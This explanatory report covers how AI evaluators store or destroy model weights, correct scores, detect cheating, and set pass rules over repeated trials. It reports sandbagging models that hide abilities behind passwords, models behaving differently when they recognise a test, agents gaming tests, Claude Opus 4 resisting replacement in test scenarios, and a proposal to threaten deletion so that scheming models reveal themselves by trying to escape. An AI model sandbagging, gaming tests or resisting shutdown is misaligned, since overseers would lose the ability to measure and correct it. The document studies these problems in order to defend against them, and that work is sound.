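NIST publishes the standard US guidance on erasing stored data. In the draft of July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, describe three methods:

- *Clear* means overwriting every location that a user can reach, or resetting the device. It defeats simple attempts at recovery.
- *Purge* makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, but may leave the device usable. Methods include a drive's built-in erase commands and destroying an encryption key.
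- *Destroy* also makes the device useless for storage, for instance by melting or burning it.

Overwriting works poorly on flash drives because they have spare capacity that ordinary commands can't reach. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, of which the user sees only 900. The other 124 may still contain old data. A fragment of a large model is of little use to a thief, but a test of 500 questions with 1,000 characters each takes up only half a megabyte, so the whole test could survive in the hidden storage. Evaluators may therefore need to erase logs that contain the questions more carefully than the weights.

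Organisations used to overwrite disks many times, up to 39 in some schemes, but the draft advises against this because it adds very little protection. It also warns against relying on shredding for anything but the least sensitive data, because a small fragment of a modern drive can hold a lot of information.

*Cryptographic erase* is usually the most practical method for weights. The evaluator encrypts the file and later destroys the key, leaving the data unreadable. Destroying the key can take a fraction of a second, whereas overwriting a 2-terabyte file at 500 megabytes per second takes over an hour. In cloud storage it may be the only option, because the customer can't access the physical drives.

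Cryptographic erase works only if nobody has previously stored the weights unencrypted on the same device and every copy of the key is destroyed, including backups and any copy left with a third party. An evaluator therefore has to plan the deletion before the weights arrive. The final version of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, announced in September 2025, says it expands the advice on cryptographic erase and refers readers to other standards for most other techniques.

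### Why nobody can prove that no copy remains

After erasing a device, an organisation can issue a certificate listing the device's serial number, the method and tool used, and the name of the person who checked the result. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that such certificates show only that somebody erased particular devices. To know whether it has erased everything, the organisation must also have tracked every device since the device arrived.

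Even good tracking misses a secret copy. Copying a file doesn't change the original, and a trillion-weight model's 2-terabyte file fits on a pocket-sized drive. An evaluator can prove that it still has the file by hashing it together with a random number that the developer has just chosen, but no equivalent calculation can prove that it has deleted every copy.

An enclave can make it easier to confirm that the evaluator's copy is gone, since it is designed to stop anyone from taking out a readable copy. It doesn't cover the developer's original, which staff may have copied many times for backups and experiments. An inspector might find a hidden copy on the developer's premises, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. So a promise to delete the original depends on contracts, penalties and the risk that an employee will report a breach.

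### Correcting a score after the test

Evaluators often find mistakes in a test long after they have used it. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, reported on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, which together made up 42% of the test.

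What an evaluator needs to correct an old score depends on the mistake in the test. If the evaluator removes a problem, it needs only a list of the problems each model solved. If the official answer or the grading program was wrong, it can rescore the stored answers. If the question itself was wrong, it has to rerun the model on the corrected question, which is possible only if someone kept the weights.

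In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two problems from Tier 4, the hardest group in FrontierMath. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the stored solutions and found that GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 had solved it. The other problem had faulty wording, so Epoch corrected it and reran it on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected version. The weaker models didn't get another attempt, so their scores could be up to about 2 percentage points too low, which is the value of one problem in the private set of 48.

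After the June revision, Epoch published new scores for a selection of notable models. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. The old scores therefore still ranked models roughly correctly, but a judgement about whether a model had reached a fixed score could have been wrong. If the pass threshold had been 40%, a model that scored 35% on the faulty version might have passed on the corrected one.

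A rerun fairly corrects an earlier result only if the rest of the set-up is the same. In November 2025 Epoch raised its token limit per problem tenfold because models kept reaching it, then reran a selection of recent models. An evaluator that stores weights for a later rerun should therefore also store the instructions, tools, limits and software from the original test. The evaluator doesn't need its own copy of the weights if the developer still offers exactly the same model.

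### Finding cheating and hidden abilities later

Transcripts are also the main evidence of cheating, which evaluators may notice only after publishing the results. The public archive for SWE-bench contains logs from the systems on its leaderboard. CAISI reports that when people discovered that agents could find the correct fix in a project's version history, others could check these logs to see how much this had affected the results. Without the logs, they would have had to rerun every system or leave the scores in doubt.

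Tools for reading transcripts are improving, so a transcript that passed review last year may be worth checking again. CAISI's AI reviewers spotted shortcuts more reliably when CAISI gave them the intended solutions, and CAISI combines the judgements of several reviewers to reduce errors. For secret tests, it suggests publishing transcripts for a representative part of the test, so that outsiders can look for problems while the other questions stay secret.

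Some faults don't appear in transcripts. A model is *sandbagging* if it conceals what it can do, for example by deliberately failing a test for dangerous abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team of researchers tried to identify which of five models another team had trained to sandbag. All five were based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, that made them look suspicious.

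In the first round, the investigators had 160 hours and could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three harmless models of sandbagging. In the second round, they could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the investigators still classified only two of the five correctly.

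This is a reason to keep the weights of a model with a suspiciously low score, because investigators cannot train the model if they have only its transcripts. The evidence is limited to a few models and one team of investigators. As Taylor and colleagues point out, an ability hidden behind a password may also be easier to bring out than one that a model conceals for its own reasons. Their results still favour training for measuring what a model can do, though it is less useful for deciding whether the model was hiding anything.

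### What the law requires people to keep

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it must document each model they put on the market, including its architecture, size and training process. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, they must keep earlier versions of this documentation for at least ten years after the model's release. Another firm, William Fry, notes that withdrawing the model does not restart this period.

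This is a duty to keep documents, not weights. It also appears to leave out a checkpoint that fails its test and never goes on the market, since the ten-year period would never begin.

Developers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk have further documentation duties. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* places these in Measure 10.1 of the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). The latter describes evaluations as integral to a model's lifecycle, so a developer that erases its test records could find it hard to show how it assessed the risks. The European Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer that has deleted a withdrawn model can still hand over documents but can't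 provide access to the model.

US agencies may destroy federal records only through procedures set by law, so Chandramouli and Hibbard strongly advise them to consult their records officers before erasing anything. Transcripts from a CAISI test could plausibly count as federal records, regardless of any deletion terms in an agreement with the developer.

### Keeping models for their own sake

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases, or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this was more than he had seen from any other laboratory. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has since repeated the promise in Claude's constitution, which describes the character the company wants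 the model to have.

One of Anthropic's reasons is that users become attached to particular models, and another is that researchers learn from comparing old models with new ones. The reason Anthropic calls the most speculative is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, including preferences about being retired and replaced.

Anthropic also cites safety as a reason to treat retired models more gently. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but behaved badly when a scenario left it no ethical options. Anthropic hopes gentler treatment will make such behaviour less likely.

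Anthropic interviews models before retiring them and records the preferences they state. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users who would miss it. Anthropic acknowledges that the interview setting and other factors can bias a model's answers, so the interviews are weak evidence of a model's preferences, if it has any. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic retired that model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and gave it a newsletter. Anthropic doesn't promise to do this for every model, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with their number, though storing weights is much cheaper.

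The promise doesn't prevent an evaluator from deleting a duplicate, since Anthropic still has the original. It also seems to permit deleting a checkpoint that failed before release, unless staff had already used it widely. But if a model's welfare is a reason to preserve it, that reason seems to apply whether or not the model was released. A developer that takes this reason seriously would quarantine a failed model instead of deleting it.

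### Theft, misuse and quiet reuse

Every stored copy is something to steal. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance per year of obtaining any one copy, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* copies gets out within *t* years is

1 − 0.99^(n × t)

If each copy carries a 1% risk per year, the risk over ten years is about 10% for one copy and about 26% for three. The 1% is only an illustration, but any steady risk adds up over time, so unnecessary copies should be deleted first and the rest should have an end date.

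Misuse matters most for a model that failed a safety test. It may have failed because it helps with cyberattacks or weapons, which would make it more attractive to a thief than the safer model that replaced it. Someone at the developer could also be tempted to use it for work the released model refuses.

Secretly reusing a failed model would undermine the test. A developer under commercial pressure could take the checkpoint out of storage, patch it and release it under a new name, or use its answers to train the next model. Comparing hashes wouldn't detect either, because the new model's weights would differ from the recorded ones.

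### Rules for a quarantine

A quarantine is meant to keep the weights available for reruns and investigations while making these risks smaller. A workable agreement would include these rules:

1. The weights stay encrypted on storage that no training system can reach, and both sides record their hash.
2. The developer and the evaluator each hold part of the key, so neither can open the file alone.
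3. Both keep a log of who opened it, when and why, and what information came out.
4. Nobody trains the model further or uses its answers as training data.
5. A written list states the grounds for opening it, such as a corrected question or suspected cheating, and names someone to settle disputes.
6. On a fixed date, both sides destroy their parts of the key unless they agree to an extension.

A trusted machine can split the key into two random-looking parts that are useless until someone combines them, much as secure multi-party computation splits a secret number. This makes the end date easy to enforce, because the evaluator can make the stored file unreadable by destroying its own part, whatever the developer does with the other. The disadvantage is that losing either part by accident also destroys the model. To guard against this, a third party can hold a spare part. The machine then picks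 a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key, and gives each party one point on it. If the key is 7 and the slope is 5, the points could be (1, 12), (2, 17) and (3, 22). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one does not. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so that a single point gives no hint of the key.) With three parts, however, two of the parties have to destroy theirs before the file becomes unreadable.

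Splitting the key protects the file only until someone opens it. Whoever controls the machine at that moment could keep the key or the weights, so the parties should open the file inside an enclave and encrypt it under a new key afterwards. The developer must also lock away or delete its other copies, though nobody can prove it has done so.

The ban on training needs an exception for investigations like those of Taylor and colleagues. An investigator could train a temporary copy to bring out hidden abilities, record the result and then destroy that copy.

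### Does the prospect of deletion change how a model behaves?

If models care about being deleted, a deletion rule could affect the test itself. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, Guive Assadi proposes using this effect to detect *scheming*, in which a model manipulates its own training so that it can later gain power for goals its developers didn't intend. Asking a model whether it is scheming is of little use, because a schemer and an honest model would both deny it.

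Assadi proposes training a model, running it in a secure data centre and telling it that its weights will soon be deleted. The threat has to be real. The model can avoid deletion only by escaping or by admitting that it is scheming. If it admits this, the researchers study it and reward it later. A schemer with long-term plans has a reason to act before the deletion, because it could not carry them out afterwards. Assadi credits the idea to an earlier post by Matthew Barnett.

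He puts the chance that the next much larger generation of language models will be schemers at 10%. He thinks a schemer would try to escape with probability 0.55 and another model with probability 0.05. An escape attempt would then be 11 times as likely from a schemer, so it would raise the probability that the model is a schemer from 10% to about 55%. Acceptance would be less informative. He gives it a probability of 0.3 for a schemer and 0.9 for another model, so it would raise the probability that the model is not a schemer from 90% to about 96%.

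He considers four objections:

- **The model may not believe the threat.** The researchers could sign a contract to pay a third party $10 billion if they fail to delete it, and show the contract to the model.
- **It may accept deletion to help later models with similar goals,** by making its whole family look safe. This depends on whether it cares who achieves the goal, and on whether it can predict what later models will want.
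- **It may expect future AI systems to reward it somehow for its sacrifice.** Assadi replies that future humans might equally want to reward a model that exposed the danger.
- **A harmless model may imitate rebellious machines from fiction.** Researchers could trace which training texts most influenced its response. In an earlier study, a conversation with HAL, from a sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was among the strongest influences on a model's answer to a similar question.

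The first commenter also argued that a model has little to gain from resisting because it is unlikely to get away. A credible reward for confessing might work better, and wouldn't require deleting anything. Others pointed out that the proposal already includes a reward, and Assadi replied that without the threat, a schemer could decline the offer and wait for a better moment. The commenter then accepted that a threat would probably reduce the reward needed, but still thought the reward mattered more than the threat and was wary of making threats at all.

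The objection changes the numbers a lot. If only 10% of schemers would try to escape, instead of 55%, an escape attempt would raise the probability that the model is scheming from 10% to only 18%.

The experiment would also be expensive because it destroys a fully trained model, so Assadi suggests that companies share the cost. They could also copy a model partway through training, alter one copy slightly, finish training both and delete one, but a model might accept deletion more readily if a very similar model survives. Researchers could spend even less by only pretending to delete the model, while altering its internal activity to make it more trusting. Assadi accepts that a real threat of deletion could be unfair to a model whose interests matter, though he argues that developers already change and delete models whenever they like.

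Nobody seems to have run the full experiment. After a talk by Assadi, an audience member falsely told Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it was taking part in it, and the model accepted deletion. This is weak evidence, since the model may not have believed the threat.

Deleting an evaluator's copy after a routine test is a much smaller threat because the original survives. Assadi's threat is also less believable to a model that has read about Anthropic's promise in training, even though the promise wouldn't cover a model trained only for this experiment.

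Whether the threat of deletion affects an ordinary score depends partly on whether the model notices it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite research showing that frontier models can recognise evaluations and behave differently during them, and can lower their performance to match a weaker model. The sandbaggers in their own study had been trained to underperform, so that study doesn't show that models do this without such training. None of this work measures how a deletion rule affects scores, which an evaluator could do by asking the same questions with and without a truthful notice about deletion. Until someone does, it seems safer to leave the disposal plan out of the model's instructions.

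### Matching the disposal to the case

The table gives a reasonable default for each case, subject to any legal duty to keep records. "Lock away" means quarantine on the terms above. In every case the evaluator should keep its transcripts in encrypted storage.

| Case | Evaluator's copy of the weights | Developer's logs of the test | Developer's checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test over the developer's online service | None exists | Delete | Keep |
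| Developer lends secret weights and the model passes | Delete once the period for disputes ends | Delete any that exist | Keep, and record the hash of the tested version |
| Model fails a safety test before release | Delete if the developer's copy is under lock; otherwise lock away | Delete | Lock away during the investigation; then delete it and any derived models, or keep it locked for welfare reasons |
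| Suspiciously low score on a test for dangerous abilities | Lock away, and train only temporary copies | Delete | Keep until the investigation ends |
| Weights changed during the test | Lock away or delete, but do not return | Delete, along with any stored memory | Lock away or delete every version saved during the test |
| Open weights | Delete at any time | None, if the evaluator ran the test itself | Deletion achieves little, because anyone may have a copy |
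| Released model reaches retirement | Delete | Delete | Lock away, with the software needed to run it |

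## Why require a pass in most trials, and what does such a pass show?

What happens to a model after a test depends on whether it passed, and a model may pass a single trial by luck. Requiring a pass in most trials can reduce the role of luck. The size of the reduction depends on the number of trials and on whether the faults in one trial recur in all the others.

### Why the same model passes once and fails the next time

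The randomness in a model's choice of words may change only the wording of its answer to a short question. On a task that takes hours, it can decide the outcome, because an agent that starts with the wrong approach may use up its whole budget on it.

Other causes lie outside the model. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, listed many of them in its 2024 guidelines for evaluators. A run may crash, a wrongly set time limit may cut it short, the instructions may be ambiguous, or a lucky guess may earn full marks. METR describes an example agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 in six runs of one task. Such a spread can mean the task is faulty, so an evaluator should investigate before counting passes.

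METR suggests fixing such faults and repeating the run, among other options. But repeating only the failed runs inflates the pass rate. Suppose a model passes 30% of single trials and gets a second chance whenever it fails. It then passes 51% of trials (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), and its chance of passing at least three out of five rises from 16% to 52%. In tests for dangerous abilities, a developer may prefer a low score, so METR treats it as evidence of gaming if the score falls significantly after the evaluator removes or repeats runs. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet done a full evaluation this way.

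### How much a majority helps

Let *p* be the model's chance of passing a single trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of passing at least *k* out of *n* is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which *j* trials succeed. With three passes required out of five, a model with p = 0.3 can pass in these ways:

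- exactly three successes: 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² ≈ 13.2%
- exactly four: 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 ≈ 2.8%
- all five: 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2%

These add up to about 16%. The table gives the same calculation for other models and for a longer test.

| Chance of passing one trial | Chance of passing at least 3 of 5 | Chance of passing at least 8 of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | Below 0.01% |
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 45% | 41% | 35% |
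| 55% | 59% | 65% |
| 70% | 84% | 95% |
| 90% | 99% | Above 99.9% |

Fifteen trials separate a model that passes 30% of the time from one that passes 70% of the time quite well, but they do little to separate 45% from 55%. An evaluator therefore has to decide which pass rates the test should tell apart before choosing the number of trials.

The verdict also doesn't show how narrowly a model passed. Suppose a model's success rate must be either 70% or 30%. A success is 7/3 times as likely at 70% as at 30%, and a failure is 3/7 times as likely, so one success and one failure cancel out. Three successes in five trials leave one success after cancelling, which favours the 70% rate by 7 to 3. Eight in fifteen gives the same ratio, as does one success in a single trial. Five in five favours the 70% rate by about 69 to 1. Evaluators should therefore publish the count along with the verdict.

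### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks in simulated company networks called ranges. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10.

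If AISI had applied a majority rule to these results, which it did not, the earlier version would have failed and the later one would have passed. But ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60% for the earlier version and about 31% to 83% for the later one. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal, so it is better to compare the versions directly. If both were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time.

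The newer checkpoint also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version could not finish that range, which makes a real improvement more likely.

AISI would need about 42 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the cost of a 100-million-token range test with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85. At that price, 42 attempts would cost about $3,600.

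Counting the steps completed in the same ten attempts gives more information than a majority rule, which would have recorded both the earlier version of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 as failures. The earlier Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

### What extra trials cannot fix

The formula accounts only for chance at a fixed success rate. A leaked answer raises that rate, so a model that has memorised the answer can pass under any majority rule.

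With a flawed grader, extra trials can make a false pass more likely. Suppose a grader accepts wrong answers 60% of the time, and a model always answers wrongly. The model has a 68% chance of passing at least 3 of 5 trials, and a 79% chance of passing at least 8 of 15. More trials measure the pass rate more precisely, but in this case the pass rate is just the grader's error rate.

A fault in the test environment can have the same effect. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The 95% interval for its success rate is about 76% to 100%, so luck is not a plausible explanation. However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*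 (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines as AISI had intended them to. Another hundred runs with the same misconfigured router would not show how often the model could succeed without this advantage.

GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, solved Zero Energy in every run it completed. An evaluator who reports results only for completed runs should also give the number of runs that stopped early, as with voided runs.

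Trials can also be correlated without any fault in the test, because some tasks suit a model and others don't. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each trial of a mixed task has an independent 50% chance of success, the overall success rate is also 50%. GPT-5 would then succeed five times in a row on about 34% of tasks, compared with 3% if every task were like the mixed ones.

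Repeating one task mainly shows whether the model can do that task. METR launches six runs per task. If an evaluator has 60 runs to estimate the model's success rate on all tasks of this kind, running 10 tasks six times each gives a standard error of about 13 percentage points, while running 60 different tasks once each gives about 6.5. Repeated runs still help an evaluator find unreliable tasks and see which successes were flukes.

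### Trying again until the model passes

A low rate of false passes applies to one attempt at the test. If a developer submits ten models, each with a 30% chance of passing a single trial, the chance that at least one of them passes overall is

1 − (1 − 0.163)^10 ≈ 83%

when the rule is three out of five, and

1 − (1 − 0.050)^10 ≈ 40%

when it is eight out of fifteen. The developer gains here by choosing among variants, as Meta could on Chatbot Arena. The figures are the same for one model that takes the whole test ten times, as long as the evaluator ignores the earlier failures.

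If one model takes the test repeatedly, the evaluator can guard against a lucky pass by adding up all its trials. Ten attempts of five trials make 50 trials, and a model that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 0.1% chance of passing more than half of them. The evaluator can't combine results from ten different models this way, because their success rates could differ, but can cap the number of submissions or make the test longer. If all ten models have a 30% success rate and must pass a majority of trials, each needs 39 trials to keep the chance of any false pass below 5%. At the median of $168 per run that Help Net Security gives for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 39 trials would cost about $6,600 per model.

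An evaluator can also make the rule ineffective without any resubmission, by choosing when to stop. Suppose the evaluator keeps running trials and declares a pass as soon as successes outnumber failures. A model that succeeds in 30% of trials will eventually reach that point with probability 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%. The evaluator has to fix in advance either the number of trials or a stopping rule that doesn't favour a pass.

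If a pass requires three successes out of five, the evaluator can safely stop once the model has three successes or three failures, since later trials can't change the verdict. For a model that succeeds in 30% or 70% of trials, this takes 3.9 trials on average instead of five. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running trials where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. Stopping because an estimate is precise is much safer than stopping because the results favour a pass, though a fixed majority rule would still have to specify the stopping conditions beforehand.

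### When one success is enough

Requiring success in most trials is often the wrong standard for a dangerous ability. A model that succeeds at a cyberattack 10% of the time has less than a 1% chance of succeeding in at least three of five trials. But an attacker who can try 20 times has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of succeeding at least once.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, although the model had succeeded in only three of ten trials. At a 30% success rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts against a real company may not be independent, because a failed attack could alert the defenders. The test, The Last Ones, had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

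A run of failures is weak evidence that an ability is absent. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten trials in a row. An evaluator needs about 300 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds 1% of the time.

A model may also fail because its token budget is too small. AISI limits each run in its set of narrower hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that models remain comparable over time. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. More trials under the old limit could not have shown that the model was able to do this.

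Treating one success as decisive also risks relying on an accident. If a fault in the set-up causes an accidental success in 1% of runs, there is about a 63% chance of at least one in 100 runs. When a model succeeds only once, the evaluator should read the transcript to find out how.

### When most trials are not enough

Someone who wants to rely on a model needs it to pass more than a bare majority of trials. If a job has 20 steps and the model completes each one correctly 70% of the time, it completes the whole job correctly less than 0.1% of the time. Yet if a test of any one step required 8 passes in 15 trials, this model would have a 95% chance of passing.

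METR shows how much the required reliability matters by reporting two time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The 80% horizon sets a stricter standard. To find them, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which one can write as

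P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human expert, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two values give β ≈ 0.81. Extending the same curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

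Even the 80% figure may be less certain than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. If that is right, a small error in the measured success rate could shift an 80% horizon in that range by many minutes.

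The strictest standard is success in every trial. In *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, Šprogar (2025) proposes twelve properties as necessary for general intelligence, with a test for each. Together the tests form the Artificial General Intelligence Testbed (AGITB). A system receives a stream of ten-bit patterns, whose meaning is not explained, and has to learn to predict the next one. It must pass all twelve tests. Nine of them use random inputs, and each of those nine requires 5,000 successes in 5,000 trials. A system with a 99.99% chance of success in each trial would have only about a 1% chance of passing all 45,000.

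Šprogar requires a system to pass all twelve tests because specialised programs can satisfy any single requirement. Failing one test is meant to rule out general intelligence, but passing all twelve does not establish it. The rule makes a lucky pass practically impossible, but the tests are public, and Šprogar was able to build a system that passed them all. It combines a small neural network with simple statistics and a built-in preference for explaining each change as a shift of the whole pattern, and he tuned it against the failures he saw during development. He says the system is not intelligent in any meaningful sense.

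One of the tests checks whether a system can discover that patterns move one place to the right at each step, but the built-in preference gives the system most of that knowledge in advance. Šprogar concludes that a pass is meaningful only if the system's designers did not know the tests, and he knows of no such pass. In this case, keeping the tests secret would have made a pass more meaningful than any number of extra trials could have.

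Requiring a pass in every trial also makes the result sensitive to faults in the test. If each of 50 tasks has an independent 1% chance of being broken, a perfect model passes all 50 only about 61% of the time.

### A pass that leads to further consideration

Requiring a model to pass most trials can serve as a quick screen before a slower examination. If the model passes, the evaluator tests it again in a more demanding way before accepting the result.

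Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models. Ten have the property in question and pass 70% of single trials, while the other 90 lack it and pass 30%. The table gives the expected results.

| Screen | Models with the property that pass | Models without it that pass | False share of passes | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 64% | 500 |
| At least 8 of 15 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 32% | 1,500 |
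| 3 of 5, then a fresh 8 of 15 for those that pass | 8.0 | 0.7 | 8% | About 850 |

When a model has to pass three out of five trials, nearly two thirds of the models accepted are false passes, because so many of the models tested lack the property. Half of MacDermott's accepted models were misaligned for the same reason. Adding the second stage cuts the false share to 8% and takes little more than half the trials needed to give every model the long test. However, two of the ten models with the property fail at one of the two stages, whereas the long test alone would miss only one in twenty of them on average.

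These figures assume that a model that passed the first stage by luck has no advantage in the second. If five of the 90 models had memorised the answers, and the second stage used the same questions, all five would pass both stages, raising the false share from 8% to about 42%. The second stage therefore needs new questions or a different kind of check, such as reading the transcripts or looking for memorised text.

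METR looks for reward hacking in its own results in two stages. Language models, keyword searches and staff first flag suspicious runs, and then several people check those runs and decide whether to change their scores. This keeps the careful reading manageable when an evaluation has about 1,000 runs. But a cheat that isn't flagged keeps its score, so checking a random sample of the unflagged runs would show how much the flagging misses.

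Some abilities can't be screened quickly in a first stage, because no program can grade them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its researchers scored the designs and found none useful. Each extra trial of such a task takes up an expert's time, so requiring a pass in most of fifteen trials would be much less practical than when the task is to write a program that either works or doesn't.

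## When are these safeguards worth their cost, and what can replace them?

Thirty-nine trials of a hacking test cost a few thousand dollars, and destroying the copy of a model held in an enclave costs almost nothing, but discarding the developer's only finished model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Whether an evaluator should ask for all three depends on how much harm a wrong result would do and who would pay to avoid it.

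### A public leaderboard with hundreds of entries

On a leaderboard, the host pays for the testing and the entrants pay for their own models. At 28 minutes per test, the pace of OpenMined's 2024 pilot, testing 300 entries in a secure enclave would take 140 hours, not counting legal review of contracts. Running entries offline on the host's machines, as Kaggle does, avoids most of this work, but only for entrants willing to give the host a working system.

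Deleting the host's copies afterwards takes little effort, and entrants would welcome it. No developer would enter if it had to destroy its original model. That requirement would also be unreasonable, since a low rank isn't a fault and 299 of the 300 entrants will finish below first place.

A majority rule doesn't suit a leaderboard either, because the aim is to rank models rather than pass or fail them. At an illustrative $200 per run, running each of 300 entries five times instead of once raises the cost from $60,000 to $300,000. The host would usually learn more by spending the difference on extra questions.

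There is also some evidence that heavy use of a test damages rankings less than one might fear. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies. In one, image classifiers kept nearly the same order on new photographs as on ImageNet, a test that thousands of papers had reused. In the other, the public standings in Kaggle competitions were a good guide to the order on hidden data. But the researchers who built those models knew what was in the training data, whereas the larger worry with a language model is that its training data included the test.

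### A safety test before release

The developer pays for the model here, and the evaluator or its funders pay for the test. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million and took 246 million H100 chip-hours, or about $2 each. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, though developers disclose too little to rule out larger ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a frontier run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 per year since 2016, a trend that would take single runs past $1 billion by 2027.

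A developer that discards a finished model loses the final training run but keeps the research behind it, which costs far more than the run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and other things, including models that the companies never released. Developers therefore already discard models, but with a safety test the decision would be only partly theirs, and it would come when the model is nearly ready to sell.

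One can put a rough price on the rule. With MacDermott's figures, a developer needs 5.6 training runs for each pass. At Grok 4's price, the extra 4.6 runs cost about $2.3 billion, and they lower the chance that the released model is misaligned from 90% to 50%. The rule is worth its cost if releasing a misaligned model would do more damage than

(4.6 × $0.49 billion) / (0.9 − 0.5) ≈ $5.6 billion

This result depends heavily on the calculation's premises. If the developer's ideas all fail together, as Matolcsi feared, the extra runs don't help. If the fault arose in fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the pretrained model and lose much less. The calculation also leaves out the option of not releasing the model, though a model with an even chance of being misaligned may not be fit for release.

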